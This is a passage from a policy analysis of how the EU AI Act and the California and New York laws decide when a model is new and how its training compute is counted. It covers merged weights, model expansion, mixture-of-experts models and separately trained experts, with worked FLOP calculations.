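OpenAI has been clearer about later releases. In the Commission's template for training summaries, providers state whether a model depends on an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It gives 11 December 2025 as the date the model entered the EU market and applies its disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of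 Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) make the same statements about those models, which entered the market on 23 April and 3 September 2026 respectively.

OpenAI therefore began at least three model lifecycles in the EU within nine months. Two of them began with models whose version numbers suggest minor updates to GPT-5. Under the Commission's rule, the statements imply a separate large pre-training run for each lifecycle, although the summaries don't mention one. The summaries also don't list the later releases that belong to each lifecycle, so an outsider can't tell where one ends.

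AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* records a training summary for Luna but none for Sol or Terra, which are also GPT-5.6 models. The group's wider survey, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), considers whether Luna might be the base model for Sol. If so, one summary could cover both, unless Sol was different enough to count as a separate model. The guidelines don't apply that test to the original provider, so common ancestry would be enough. Another possibility is that Sol and Terra descend from GPT-5.5, whose summary already covers its later releases, and that OpenAI trained Luna separately. Or OpenAI may owe two more summaries. The shared family name is consistent with all of these explanations.

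Other companies draw the boundaries differently. AI Accountability Lab found that Google files summaries by broad category, such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", even where the models and their training differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models within a family, and these often show important technical differences as well as different market dates. Filing by family is reasonable if every member comes from one pre-training run, but members from separate runs are separate models, and the company must publish a summary for each. This now matters for enforcement, since AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which has found 80 summaries so far, cites a Euractiv report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

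### "Substantially modified" versions in California and New York

Whether two releases are the same model matters less under the American laws. California and New York require developers to issue a transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model as well as for a new one, so a major update needs a report whether or not it counts as a new model. A minor update to an existing frontier model doesn't need one, even if the developer renames it.

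SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. This lets developers adapt the test to new techniques, but two companies could make similar changes and reach different conclusions. Smaller frontier developers have the reporting duty but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

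The AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explains why this definition doesn't carry over to general-purpose models. Such models have no single intended purpose to alter, and a test of whether compliance has changed is circular when the aim is to find out which duties apply.

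The European and American approaches give different results for the same release by an original developer:

| Release | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Small update with a new name | Same model; update the documents as needed | No new report |
| Much stronger version after heavy reinforcement learning | Same model; continue the risk assessment | New report, because the modification is almost certainly substantial |
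| New large model from a separate pre-training run | New model | New report if its total is above 10^26 FLOP |
| Small model under the same name from a separate run | New model with its own total | No report if its total is 10^26 FLOP or less |

The table applies only if the existing model is already above the relevant threshold. If it isn't, even a small update that takes the model past 10^26 FLOP makes it a frontier model, and the developer arguably has to report it as new.

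### Reporting only the best variant

The American approach can be burdensome when a developer releases many substantially different variants of one base model. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, proposes that if several variants of the same foundation model exceed a compute threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose it by public or private benchmarks, its own overall evaluation or other criteria.

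The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. That is plausible for variants that differ mainly in tone or speed. But the Forum also acknowledges that variants of one base may have "qualitatively different capabilities", which weakens the case for examining only one. Suppose a developer makes a coding variant with the highest average score and a biology variant that scores lower overall but gives much better help with dangerous experiments. The developer would have to report only the coding variant. Requiring a report on the most capable variant for each type of serious risk would reduce this problem without requiring a full report on every release.

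The proposal limits reporting but doesn't reduce any variant's compute total. The Forum does exclude discarded branches, since they don't explicitly contribute to the final model. If a developer trains five variants from one base and releases one, it counts only the compute for the base and the released variant.

### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

Ancestry and compute are indirect ways of deciding whether a model is new. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour instead. Their study, like the one by Erben and colleagues, is external work for the Joint Research Centre. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, but a regulator can measure how much its behaviour has changed and choose a limit.

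Storing a model's weights in another format or running identical calculations on different chips does not create a new model, because its behaviour stays the same. Better prompts and access to tools may improve results, but they change the system around the model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, as do techniques that remove knowledge, delete some of the weights or store them less precisely.

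The method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests the original and altered models on tasks of graded difficulty and estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels and C₁′ to C₄′ are the altered model's. If d exceeds a set limit, the altered model counts as new, or at least meets one criterion for being new.

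The paper considers using only the largest single difference, but the sum detects gradual change better. Suppose the limit is 1 and a developer makes three updates, each raising a different capability by 0.4. The sum of the differences from the original model is then 1.2, which is over the limit, while the largest single difference is still 0.4. This works only if the evaluator keeps comparing with the original. If each update were compared with the version just before it, the sum would be 0.4 every time, and a developer could keep making such updates indefinitely without having a new model.

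Their second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is based on the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. CAPA adjusts for expected agreement because two very accurate models will often agree simply by being right. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is about 65%. If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A score below a chosen limit would indicate a new model.

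The two methods can give opposite results. An altered model might match the original on every question up to a certain difficulty and do far better at the next level, so its answers would be mostly the same but its capability profile would rise. Another model might have the same overall abilities but succeed and fail on different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model, and because comparing answers depends heavily on which benchmarks the evaluator chooses.

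Running these tests after every change would be burdensome, so they also consider simpler stand-ins such as compute, cost and the amount of data. A regulator would first need experiments to check that a stand-in predicts changes in behaviour. In one suggested experiment, researchers would store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measure how each model's profile changed. Compute would not help here, because reducing precision this way needs no training. Compute is also an inconsistent guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

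The study reports no results from such experiments and sets no limits, which the authors regard as a policy decision. Capability profiles also leave a serious gap for laws about risk, because they measure what a model can do and ignore what it tends to do. A developer could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its profile. The authors suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave this to future work.

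The results of the Commission's lifecycle rule and a behavioural test would differ most for reasoning models. If GPT-4o was the base for o1, as Epoch AI thinks probable, the two are one model under the lifecycle rule, but o1 might well count as a new model under a behavioural test because it scores much higher in science and mathematics.

### Similar models under the EU Code of Practice

Comparisons of this kind already have a limited role in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can avoid this testing if it shows that the model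 is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the Code. That judgement depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a provider of a "similarly safe or safer" model also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. These exemptions let a provider reuse safety evidence, but the two models and their compute totals remain separate. They are most helpful for models that the lifecycle rule treats as separate. For example, a provider that trains two sizes from scratch with 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP has two models above the European threshold. If the larger one has been through the full process and the smaller one qualifies as similarly safe, the provider can release the smaller one without a second round of outside evaluation.

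## Merged models and models started from earlier weights

In the cases so far, each set of weights came from one earlier set, such as a base model or a previous version that the developer trained further. Developers also average several sets of weights into one, and start new or larger models from old weights. The finished model can derive from several earlier models that share some of their training, and its compute total depends on how a regulator counts that shared training.

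### How developers combine weights

The simplest way to merge two or more models of identical design is to average them, setting each weight to the mean of the weights in that position. For three models with 400 billion weights each, this takes about 1.2 × 10^12 operations, roughly as many as one of the models needs to process one or two tokens of text. Nearly all the compute used to produce a merged model was therefore used to train the original models.

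Erben and colleagues describe two forms of merging. In checkpoint averaging, the developer averages copies of the weights saved at different points in one training run. This smooths out some of the step-to-step noise in the weights, so the model tends to do better on material it has not seen. In the other form, sometimes called a "model soup", the developer combines models trained on different kinds of data. For example, the developer might fine-tune three copies of one base model, one each on code, mathematics and medicine, and average their weights.

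If B stands for the base model's weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the changes made by training each copy, the merged weights are

B + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

An equal average of three models trained from the same base keeps all of the base's weights but only a third of each model's changes to them. Developers can weight the models unequally, though giving one a larger share usually reduces what the others contribute. Averaging models that began from different random weights is much harder, because a weight in one model has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in another.

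Merging is attractive because separate teams can train branches at the same time, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Running three models separately and combining their answers would take about three times as much. Erben and colleagues report that merging parallel branches is standard at some providers, citing Meta's account of Llama 3, and that checkpoint averaging is already common in frontier development. They expect only modest gains, which they do not quantify, and write that combining two independently trained models does not raise capabilities in proportion to the compute used to train them.

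In a warm start, the developer begins a new training run from existing weights instead of random ones. In model expansion, the developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network and then trains that network.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes three copies of it with 2 × 10^24 each, and averages the three. Each parent of the merged model has a total of 8 × 10^24. There are three obvious ways to count the merged model's compute:

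- *The sum* adds the parents' full totals: 3 × 8 × 10^24 = 2.4 × 10^25.
- *The largest parent* takes the highest single total and ignores the rest: 8 × 10^24.
- *The union* lists every training run behind any of the parents, strikes out repeats and adds what remains: 6 × 10^24 + 3 × 2 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25.

The merged model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 under the sum and union rules, but not under the largest-parent rule. Training after the merge adds to the total under all three rules.

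The rules behave differently when the parents are related in other ways:

| What the developer averages | Sum | Largest parent | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches of 2 × 10^24 from a base of 6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Three checkpoints of one run, saved at 7, 8 and 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 each | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

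The checkpoint row is a strong argument against the sum rule. The developer has done one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the sum rule gives more than twice that, and averaging more checkpoints would raise the total further.

The sum can greatly overstate the compute behind real models too. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training the largest version of Llama 3 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and their educated guess for its supervised fine-tuning is 3.5 × 10^23. If Meta had merged three branches that each used that much fine-tuning, the sum would be about 1.15 × 10^26, above the American threshold, because it counts the pre-training three times. The union would be about 3.9 × 10^25, barely more than the base model alone.

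The largest-parent rule, by contrast, can undercount training compute. A developer could take the base model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, train ten branches from it with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and merge them. Each parent would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the merged model would stay under the European threshold even though its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

Under the union rule, a developer cannot lower its total by training in parallel rather than in sequence. If the developer in the first example had trained one copy on code, then mathematics, then medicine, the total would have been (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) × 10^24, again 1.2 × 10^25. The largest-parent rule would put the parallel version a third lower for the same amount of computation.

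### The case for the union, and its weak point

Erben and colleagues recommend counting the union of the training compute for both forms of merging. Merging produces a new set of weights, so it falls under their default rule of counting whatever compute directly updates a deployed model's weights. For checkpoint averaging, each checkpoint adds only the compute used since the previous one, so the total is the same as for ordinary training. For branches, the developer counts the shared base's training once and adds each branch's own training.

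Discarded branches don't count, so a decision at the end of development can change the total. With the base of 6 × 10^24, merging two of the three branches gives exactly 10^25, which is not "greater than" the threshold, but merging all three puts the model over it.

The study also acknowledges that counting the full compute of all the parents overstates what the merged model can do. The union removes the double counting but only part of the overstatement. Where parents share no ancestor, as in the last row of the table, the union equals the sum. Merging two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model above the European threshold, even if it were hardly better than either parent. The problem is milder for branches from one base but remains, because simple averaging dilutes each branch's contribution while the union counts its training in full.

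That matters for research as well as for fairness. Erben and colleagues use merging as their example of how a threshold can discourage developers from using a useful technique. A developer whose models are just under the threshold might avoid a merge that takes almost no compute and makes the product somewhat better, because the merge would bring new legal duties.

In the EU, a provider in this position can argue that its merged model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission says the provider should support the argument with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores about the same as the models it was merged from would have a reasonable case. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission decides.

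The study's advice is less consistent for "bootstrapped" models, where a developer uses existing weights to initialise a new model or combines several models into a larger one. One such design joins separately trained expert models into a single network. For bootstrapped models, the study recommends counting the largest parent's compute, because these models mostly draw on abilities their parents already had. It acknowledges that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but it found no evidence that this was becoming common or that it saved compute. It therefore prefers the simpler rule for now and suggests that regulators change it if developers exploit it.

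Initialisation and merging can be almost the same operation. Suppose a developer averages three branches and then trains the result briefly with 10^23 FLOP. If the average is a merge, the total is 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. If it is the initialisation of a new model, the total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the later training adds to the largest parent. The weights are the same either way. It would be better to use the union for both, because parents are counted on the grounds that their training shaped the deployed weights, and this is equally true in both cases.

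### What paragraph 121 settles

Paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines covers models made by merging or averaging weights, and models that integrate existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation". In all these cases, the provider should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" in the cumulative total.

"The combined model weights" is best read as the weights that went into the merge. A provider might take the phrase literally, as the weights after the merge, so that only later training counts. The sentence would then be nearly pointless, because the general rule already covers later training.

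On this reading, paragraph 121 rules out the largest-parent rule in the main example, because that rule would ignore two branches and leave out 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training that went into the combined weights. It also differs from Erben and colleagues on initialisation, which it treats the same way as merging.

The paragraph doesn't say how to count a shared ancestor. The best reading of the law is the union, which counts the base model's training once, because the AI Act's threshold is for the amount of computation "used" in training and the developer in the example ran that training only once. A provider could instead add the three parents' cumulative totals, as the guidelines define them, but the result would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than anyone performed. A worked example in the guidelines would have removed the doubt.

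The guidelines also leave a gap for small models. Paragraph 121 refers only to cumulative compute, whereas the narrower count for the 10^23 line covers only compute for "parameter updates in the model". If a firm merges three branches of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each from a base of 6 × 10^22, their combined compute is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, counting the shared base once. But averaging involves no training, so the firm could claim that the merged model has had no updates of its own. Treating the parents' updates as the model's updates makes more sense, but the guidelines don't specify this.

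The Commission's lifecycle rule is easy to apply to a merge when all the branches belong to one provider and come from one large pre-training run. The merged model is then a later stage of the same model. This also resolves the earlier problem of sibling chat and coding models that are each below 10^25 FLOP but above it together. Once the provider merges them, the training of both branches clearly counts toward the threshold because it has gone into one set of weights.

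A merged model is harder to classify when its parents come from two separate large pre-training runs. It is downstream of both runs, so it could be a later version of either parent or a new model, and the guidelines have no rule for choosing between the parents. The classification could affect the compliance deadline. If one parent was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 and the other arrived a year later, the provider might argue that the merged model continues the older one and has until August 2027 to comply.

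The one-third test that the Commission dropped for a provider's own modifications would have treated some merged models as distinct from their bases. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) set the limit for the systemic-risk duties at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which was a third of the legal threshold, not a third of the original model's compute, as Clifford Chance described it. Each branch in the main example used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have remained a version of the base. The merged model contains 6 × 10^24 FLOP of branch training, so it would probably have counted as a distinct model.

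For branches of one base, California's definition gives much the same result as the union. With every figure in the main example multiplied by ten, the law counts 6 × 10^25 for the "original training run" and another 6 × 10^25 for "any subsequent fine-tuning". The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold. A developer could reply that the law refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, choose one branch as that model, and call the merge a modification that took almost no compute. The total would then be 8 × 10^25, below the threshold. This argument seems weaker, because the developer also applied the other two rounds of fine-tuning to a preceding foundation model. If the parents come from separate pre-training runs, there are two original runs, but the text refers to only one.

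### Starting a larger model from a smaller one

Expansion raises a different problem because it can reduce the compute a developer needs. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the developer adds new weights to a trained model, either deriving them from the existing weights or setting them separately. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

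They estimate the saving at 20 to 76%, based on studies from 2022 to 2024:

- One method, LiGO, reused models half the size of the target. It saved 44.7% of the compute for BERT-Base, a language model, and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium.
- A second, Mango, saved 39.2% for BERT-Base, 59.9% for GPT-Base and 76.4% for DeiT-B.
- Other methods saved up to 22% and up to about 52%, and one sped up pre-training by as much as 2.2 times.

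The top of the range comes from DeiT-B, which classifies images. All the named models are also tiny by current standards. BERT-Base has about 110 million weights, and GPT2-Medium has around 350 million. The studies are good evidence that expansion can save compute, but the range is a weak guide to how much it would save for a model a thousand times larger.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could use expansion to avoid a threshold. The first, which they also describe for fine-tuning, is to train in two stages that are each below the threshold but exceed it together. They thought the AI Act would probably count both stages, and paragraph 121, published later, supports that view by naming weight initialisation. Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed SB 1047 had much the same gaps here as for fine-tuning.

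In the second stage, the developer may freeze the old weights and train only the new ones, but the frozen weights still take part in the calculations and add to the compute total. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen weight, instead of the usual six. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then adds 50 billion weights and trains only those on another 10 trillion tokens. The second stage uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the new weights and 4 × 10^24 for the frozen ones, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer who counted only the new weights in the second stage would get a total of 9 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model was below the European threshold.

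The other route is harder to close because, if expansion works well enough, the two stages together stay below the threshold and still produce a model that matches one that would have crossed it. The total saving depends on how much compute the small model takes. In LiGO's case, a half-sized model trained on the same amount of text would take about half the compute of the full one. Adding that 50% to the 55.3% needed for BERT-Base's expansion gives about 105% of the full model's compute, so the saving disappears once both stages count. Pistillo and Villalobos also show a case in which the small model took only 1% of the total compute and the grown models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute. At that rate, a model that would normally need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could be trained with around 9 × 10^24.

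They propose a lower threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 if regulators assume the largest saving. The savings vary too widely for one fixed threshold to work well. An expanded model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to an ordinary model at about 6.3 × 10^25 if expansion saved 20% of the compute, and to one at 2.1 × 10^26 if it saved 76%. Regulators would also have to decide how much a developer must add before the lower threshold applies, since otherwise adding a few weights could halve a model's limit.

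Better data and better network designs also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but none of the enacted laws lowers its threshold for developers who use them. It would be simpler and more consistent to count both stages in full and revise the general threshold when training becomes more efficient.

### Weights with an unknown history

All of these rules assume that the developer knows how much compute went into the parent models. This assumption is realistic inside one company but much less realistic for weights from a public repository. Hugging Face listed more than a million models in December 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and a merged model there may have been made from other merged models.

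The downloaded files show how many weights a model has and how they are arranged, but not how much text it processed in training, which is also an input to the standard formula. Size alone is a poor guide to training compute. One reference model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion weights and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million weights but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

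Knowing the size of the data set may not be enough either. A third reference model, with 2.6 billion weights, had a data set of 61 billion tokens, but its developer went through the data 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Someone who knew only the size of the data set would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. Estimating from hardware is no easier for a downloader, because it requires the original developer's records of chips and running time.

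Counting shared compute only once requires knowing how the parent models are related, even when the total for each is reliable. Suppose a firm merges two downloaded models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. If they are unrelated, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If they share a base of 7 × 10^24, it is 9 × 10^24. Comparing the weights may reveal a common ancestor, since fine-tuned copies usually stay numerically close to their base, but it won't show how much compute went into that ancestor.

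The other two counting rules set limits on the union, which can't be lower than the largest parent's total or higher than the sum of the parents' totals. If a firm merges three public models of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25 whatever the parents' ancestry. If the largest parent is above 10^25 FLOP, the merged model is over the threshold. Shared ancestry affects the result only when the threshold lies between the two limits.

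In those cases the Commission's 30% margin still applies, and the provider should record its assumptions and uncertainties. If the provider has to notify the Commission, it must also explain how it approximated any missing information. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines have fallback figures for firms that modify another company's model and can't know or estimate its original compute. Those figures help decide whether the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Paragraph 121 has no fallback, so a firm that merges weights of unknown origin has no official default for the parent models' compute.

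## Mixture-of-experts models

In the standard formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, N is the number of weights a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all its weights, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share, so a developer that enters the total can overstate its compute thirtyfold. Counting is harder still when a developer trains the experts as separate models and joins them afterwards.

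### Experts and routers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel feedforward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token.

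Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the company Arcee, is a useful example because its developers published both its dimensions and its token count. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a stack of 60 layers. The first six are dense. Each of the other 54 has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that processes every token. When a token reaches one of these 54 layers:

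1. The router gives each of the 256 experts a score, based on the token's current internal representation.
2. It adds a correction to each score, which training raises for underused experts and lowers for overused ones, and selects the four experts with the highest results.
3. Those four experts and the shared expert process the token.
4. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to selected experts with higher scores.

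The next layer makes a new selection, so a token passes through 216 of the model's 13,824 selectable experts in total.

The published dimensions imply that each of these experts has about 28 million weights. Together the experts hold roughly 391 billion of the model's 400 billion weights, but each token uses only one in 64 experts, or about 6 billion weights. The token also uses about 7 billion weights in the attention parts, the shared experts, the dense layers and the vocabulary tables. These add up to the 13 billion "active" weights in the report.

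### Why one expert is not a model

The experts in Trinity Large depend on the rest of the model, which weakens the argument a developer might make that it had trained thousands of small models instead of one large one. Each expert turns one list of internal numbers into another, relies on the attention parts for context, and cannot read or write text. Experts are also not paired across layers, so the seventeenth expert in one layer has no special connection to the seventeenth in the next. During training, the error in the model's final prediction determines the adjustments to every weight that took part, so the other components shape what each expert learns.

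Experts may still specialise by subject to some degree. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues wrote in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) that experts trained together did not seem to do so. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found more specialisation. In every subject and layer examined, some experts had a disproportionate share of the neurons associated with that subject alone. But an expert that handles a lot of mathematics still can't solve a mathematics problem without the rest of the network.

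An expert cannot by itself perform the wide range of tasks that the European and Californian definitions require. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a single large pre-training run also suggests a single model.

Counting each expert separately would make the thresholds meaningless. If the router spreads the work evenly, each selectable expert in Trinity Large processes one sixty-fourth of the training tokens, and training it takes about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The whole model would need about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirty times the American threshold, for one such expert to reach 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three main thresholds.

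### Active weights or total weights

Arcee pre-trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. The choice of N determines which side of the European threshold it falls on:

| Weights entered as N | Pre-training compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
| Total, 400 billion | 4.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion |

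Trinity Large is a general-purpose model well below the systemic-risk threshold if its training compute is calculated from active weights, but it would have crossed that threshold a quarter of the way through pre-training if total weights were used. The difference is far larger than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

Training compute should be calculated from active weights because the thresholds are measured in operations. When the router doesn't select an expert for a token, that expert does no multiplications for the token, and training on the token doesn't adjust the expert's weights. Every expert is trained, but only on its share of the text, so multiplying all 400 billion weights by all 17 trillion tokens would count a huge number of operations that never happened.

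Compute can also be estimated from hardware. Arcee used a cluster of 2,048 chips. If each had sustained 10^15 operations per second, the active-weight figure of 1.3 × 10^24 operations would have taken about a week, and the total-weight figure of 4.1 × 10^25 about seven and a half months. Chip records would agree with the active-weight figure because they reflect only the work the chips did. Erben and colleagues make this point and advise developers to count only the experts that the router activates.

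For neural networks in general, the European Commission's guidelines multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so only the active weights of a mixture-of-experts model count. The annex also gives the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, but only for "some dense large language models", whose total and active weights are the same. A hasty reader could apply this formula to mixture-of-experts models, which the annex doesn't mention by name. One worked example would prevent the mistake. California's definition also refers to the quantity of computing power used, so it should give the same result.

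The figure of 1.3 × 10^24 leaves out two things, but neither brings the model near 10^25:

- *Attention between tokens.* The formula ignores the operations that compare tokens with one another. Erben and colleagues found that a fuller calculation raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B by about 6%. The share is larger in a model with few active weights. For Trinity Large, the published dimensions suggest up to a fifth during pre-training.
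- *Synthetic data.* Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the training data. If that text is not publicly accessible, the guidelines count the compute that produced it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so the generating model would have needed more than 500 billion active weights to bring the total to 10^25, unless DatologyAI discarded a great deal of its output.

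Active compute arguably understates what these models can do. Sirovatka and colleagues write that they made Trinity Large so sparse to maximise its capacity while keeping the number of active weights low. If this works, a model with 400 billion total weights should be more capable than a dense one with 13 billion, even though the formula gives them the same compute for the same text. But as with model expansion, this is a reason to revise the general threshold rather than to count operations that never happened.

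### Training the experts separately

In the designs described so far, the experts are trained together from the start. Developers can also train several complete models and use their feedforward parts as the experts of a new one. Each expert then comes from a model that could read and write text by itself, so the argument against counting experts separately is no longer conclusive.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues, then at Meta, developed Branch-Train-MiX to combine separately trained copies of a model into one mixture-of-experts model. They made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a dense model with 7 billion weights, and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The method's main practical attraction is that the copies needed no communication during this stage. The researchers then used the feedforward parts of the three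 copies and the original model as four experts in each layer. They averaged the remaining weights, including the attention parts, added a router, and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens.

The joined model averaged 47.9 across five groups of benchmarks, against 40.7 for the original Llama 2 7B and 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data. Its mathematics score rose from 8.6 to 27.4 and its coding score from 16.8 to 34.0. In a shorter test, freezing the experts during the joint stage barely changed the average. The experts had apparently learned most of what they needed before that stage, and joint training mainly adjusted the rest of the network to use them.

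This small model's training compute is very close to the European threshold for general-purpose models. Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to pre-train on 2 trillion tokens. The three specialised runs add about 1.9 × 10^22 and the joint stage about 5 × 10^21. Counting every run once gives 1.08 × 10^23, just above the threshold. Counting only the code model, which is the constituent with the most compute, plus the joint stage gives 9.8 × 10^22, just below it.

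Later designs have reduced or removed the joint stage. In FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), organisations can contribute experts without sharing their data. The researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. For each simulated private data set, they placed a new expert beside a frozen copy of the public one and trained the new expert on 50 billion tokens. Because every new expert was trained to work with the same frozen public expert, the new experts could also work with one another. Each had its own row of router weights, and the researchers stacked the rows to form the complete router.

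The finished model has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Without an optional stage of router training it reached 51.3, although nobody had trained that version as a whole. A developer who looked only for a training run of the finished model would find none and could report zero training compute.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to post-training. The researchers started with a finished chat model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts each went through further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers then combined the four with an expert from the original model and trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model's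 overall score was 49.1, compared with 31.3 for the original model, 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX, and 50.5 for a single dense model retrained on everything, including the further pre-training.

### Ten models joined into one

Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into a mixture-of-experts model, should count as 10^26 FLOP. Their largest-parent rule gives 10^25 FLOP, though they concede the rule could hide compute. It relies on an analogy with ensembles, which combine the answers of separate models, usually without adding new abilities.

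The Commission's guidelines give a different total because paragraph 121 includes the compute behind reused weights, and all ten models contributed weights. If the models were unrelated, the total is 10^26, ten times the study's figure. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten, so the study's figure of 10^25 would put the joined model at a tenth of California's threshold. A total of 10^26 would put it exactly at that threshold, and any training of the router would take it over, provided that California's phrase "the original training run" can cover ten runs.

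In Europe, the difference between the two rules matters most when the constituent models are smaller. A model built from ten unrelated models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP under the study's rule and 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the guidelines, so it would be presumed to pose systemic risk only under the guidelines.

The full factor of ten depends on the models having nothing in common. If they share a base, counting its training once brings the two answers closer:

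| Ten constituents of 10^25 FLOP each | Largest constituent | Every run counted once |
|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Shared base of 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Shared base of 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

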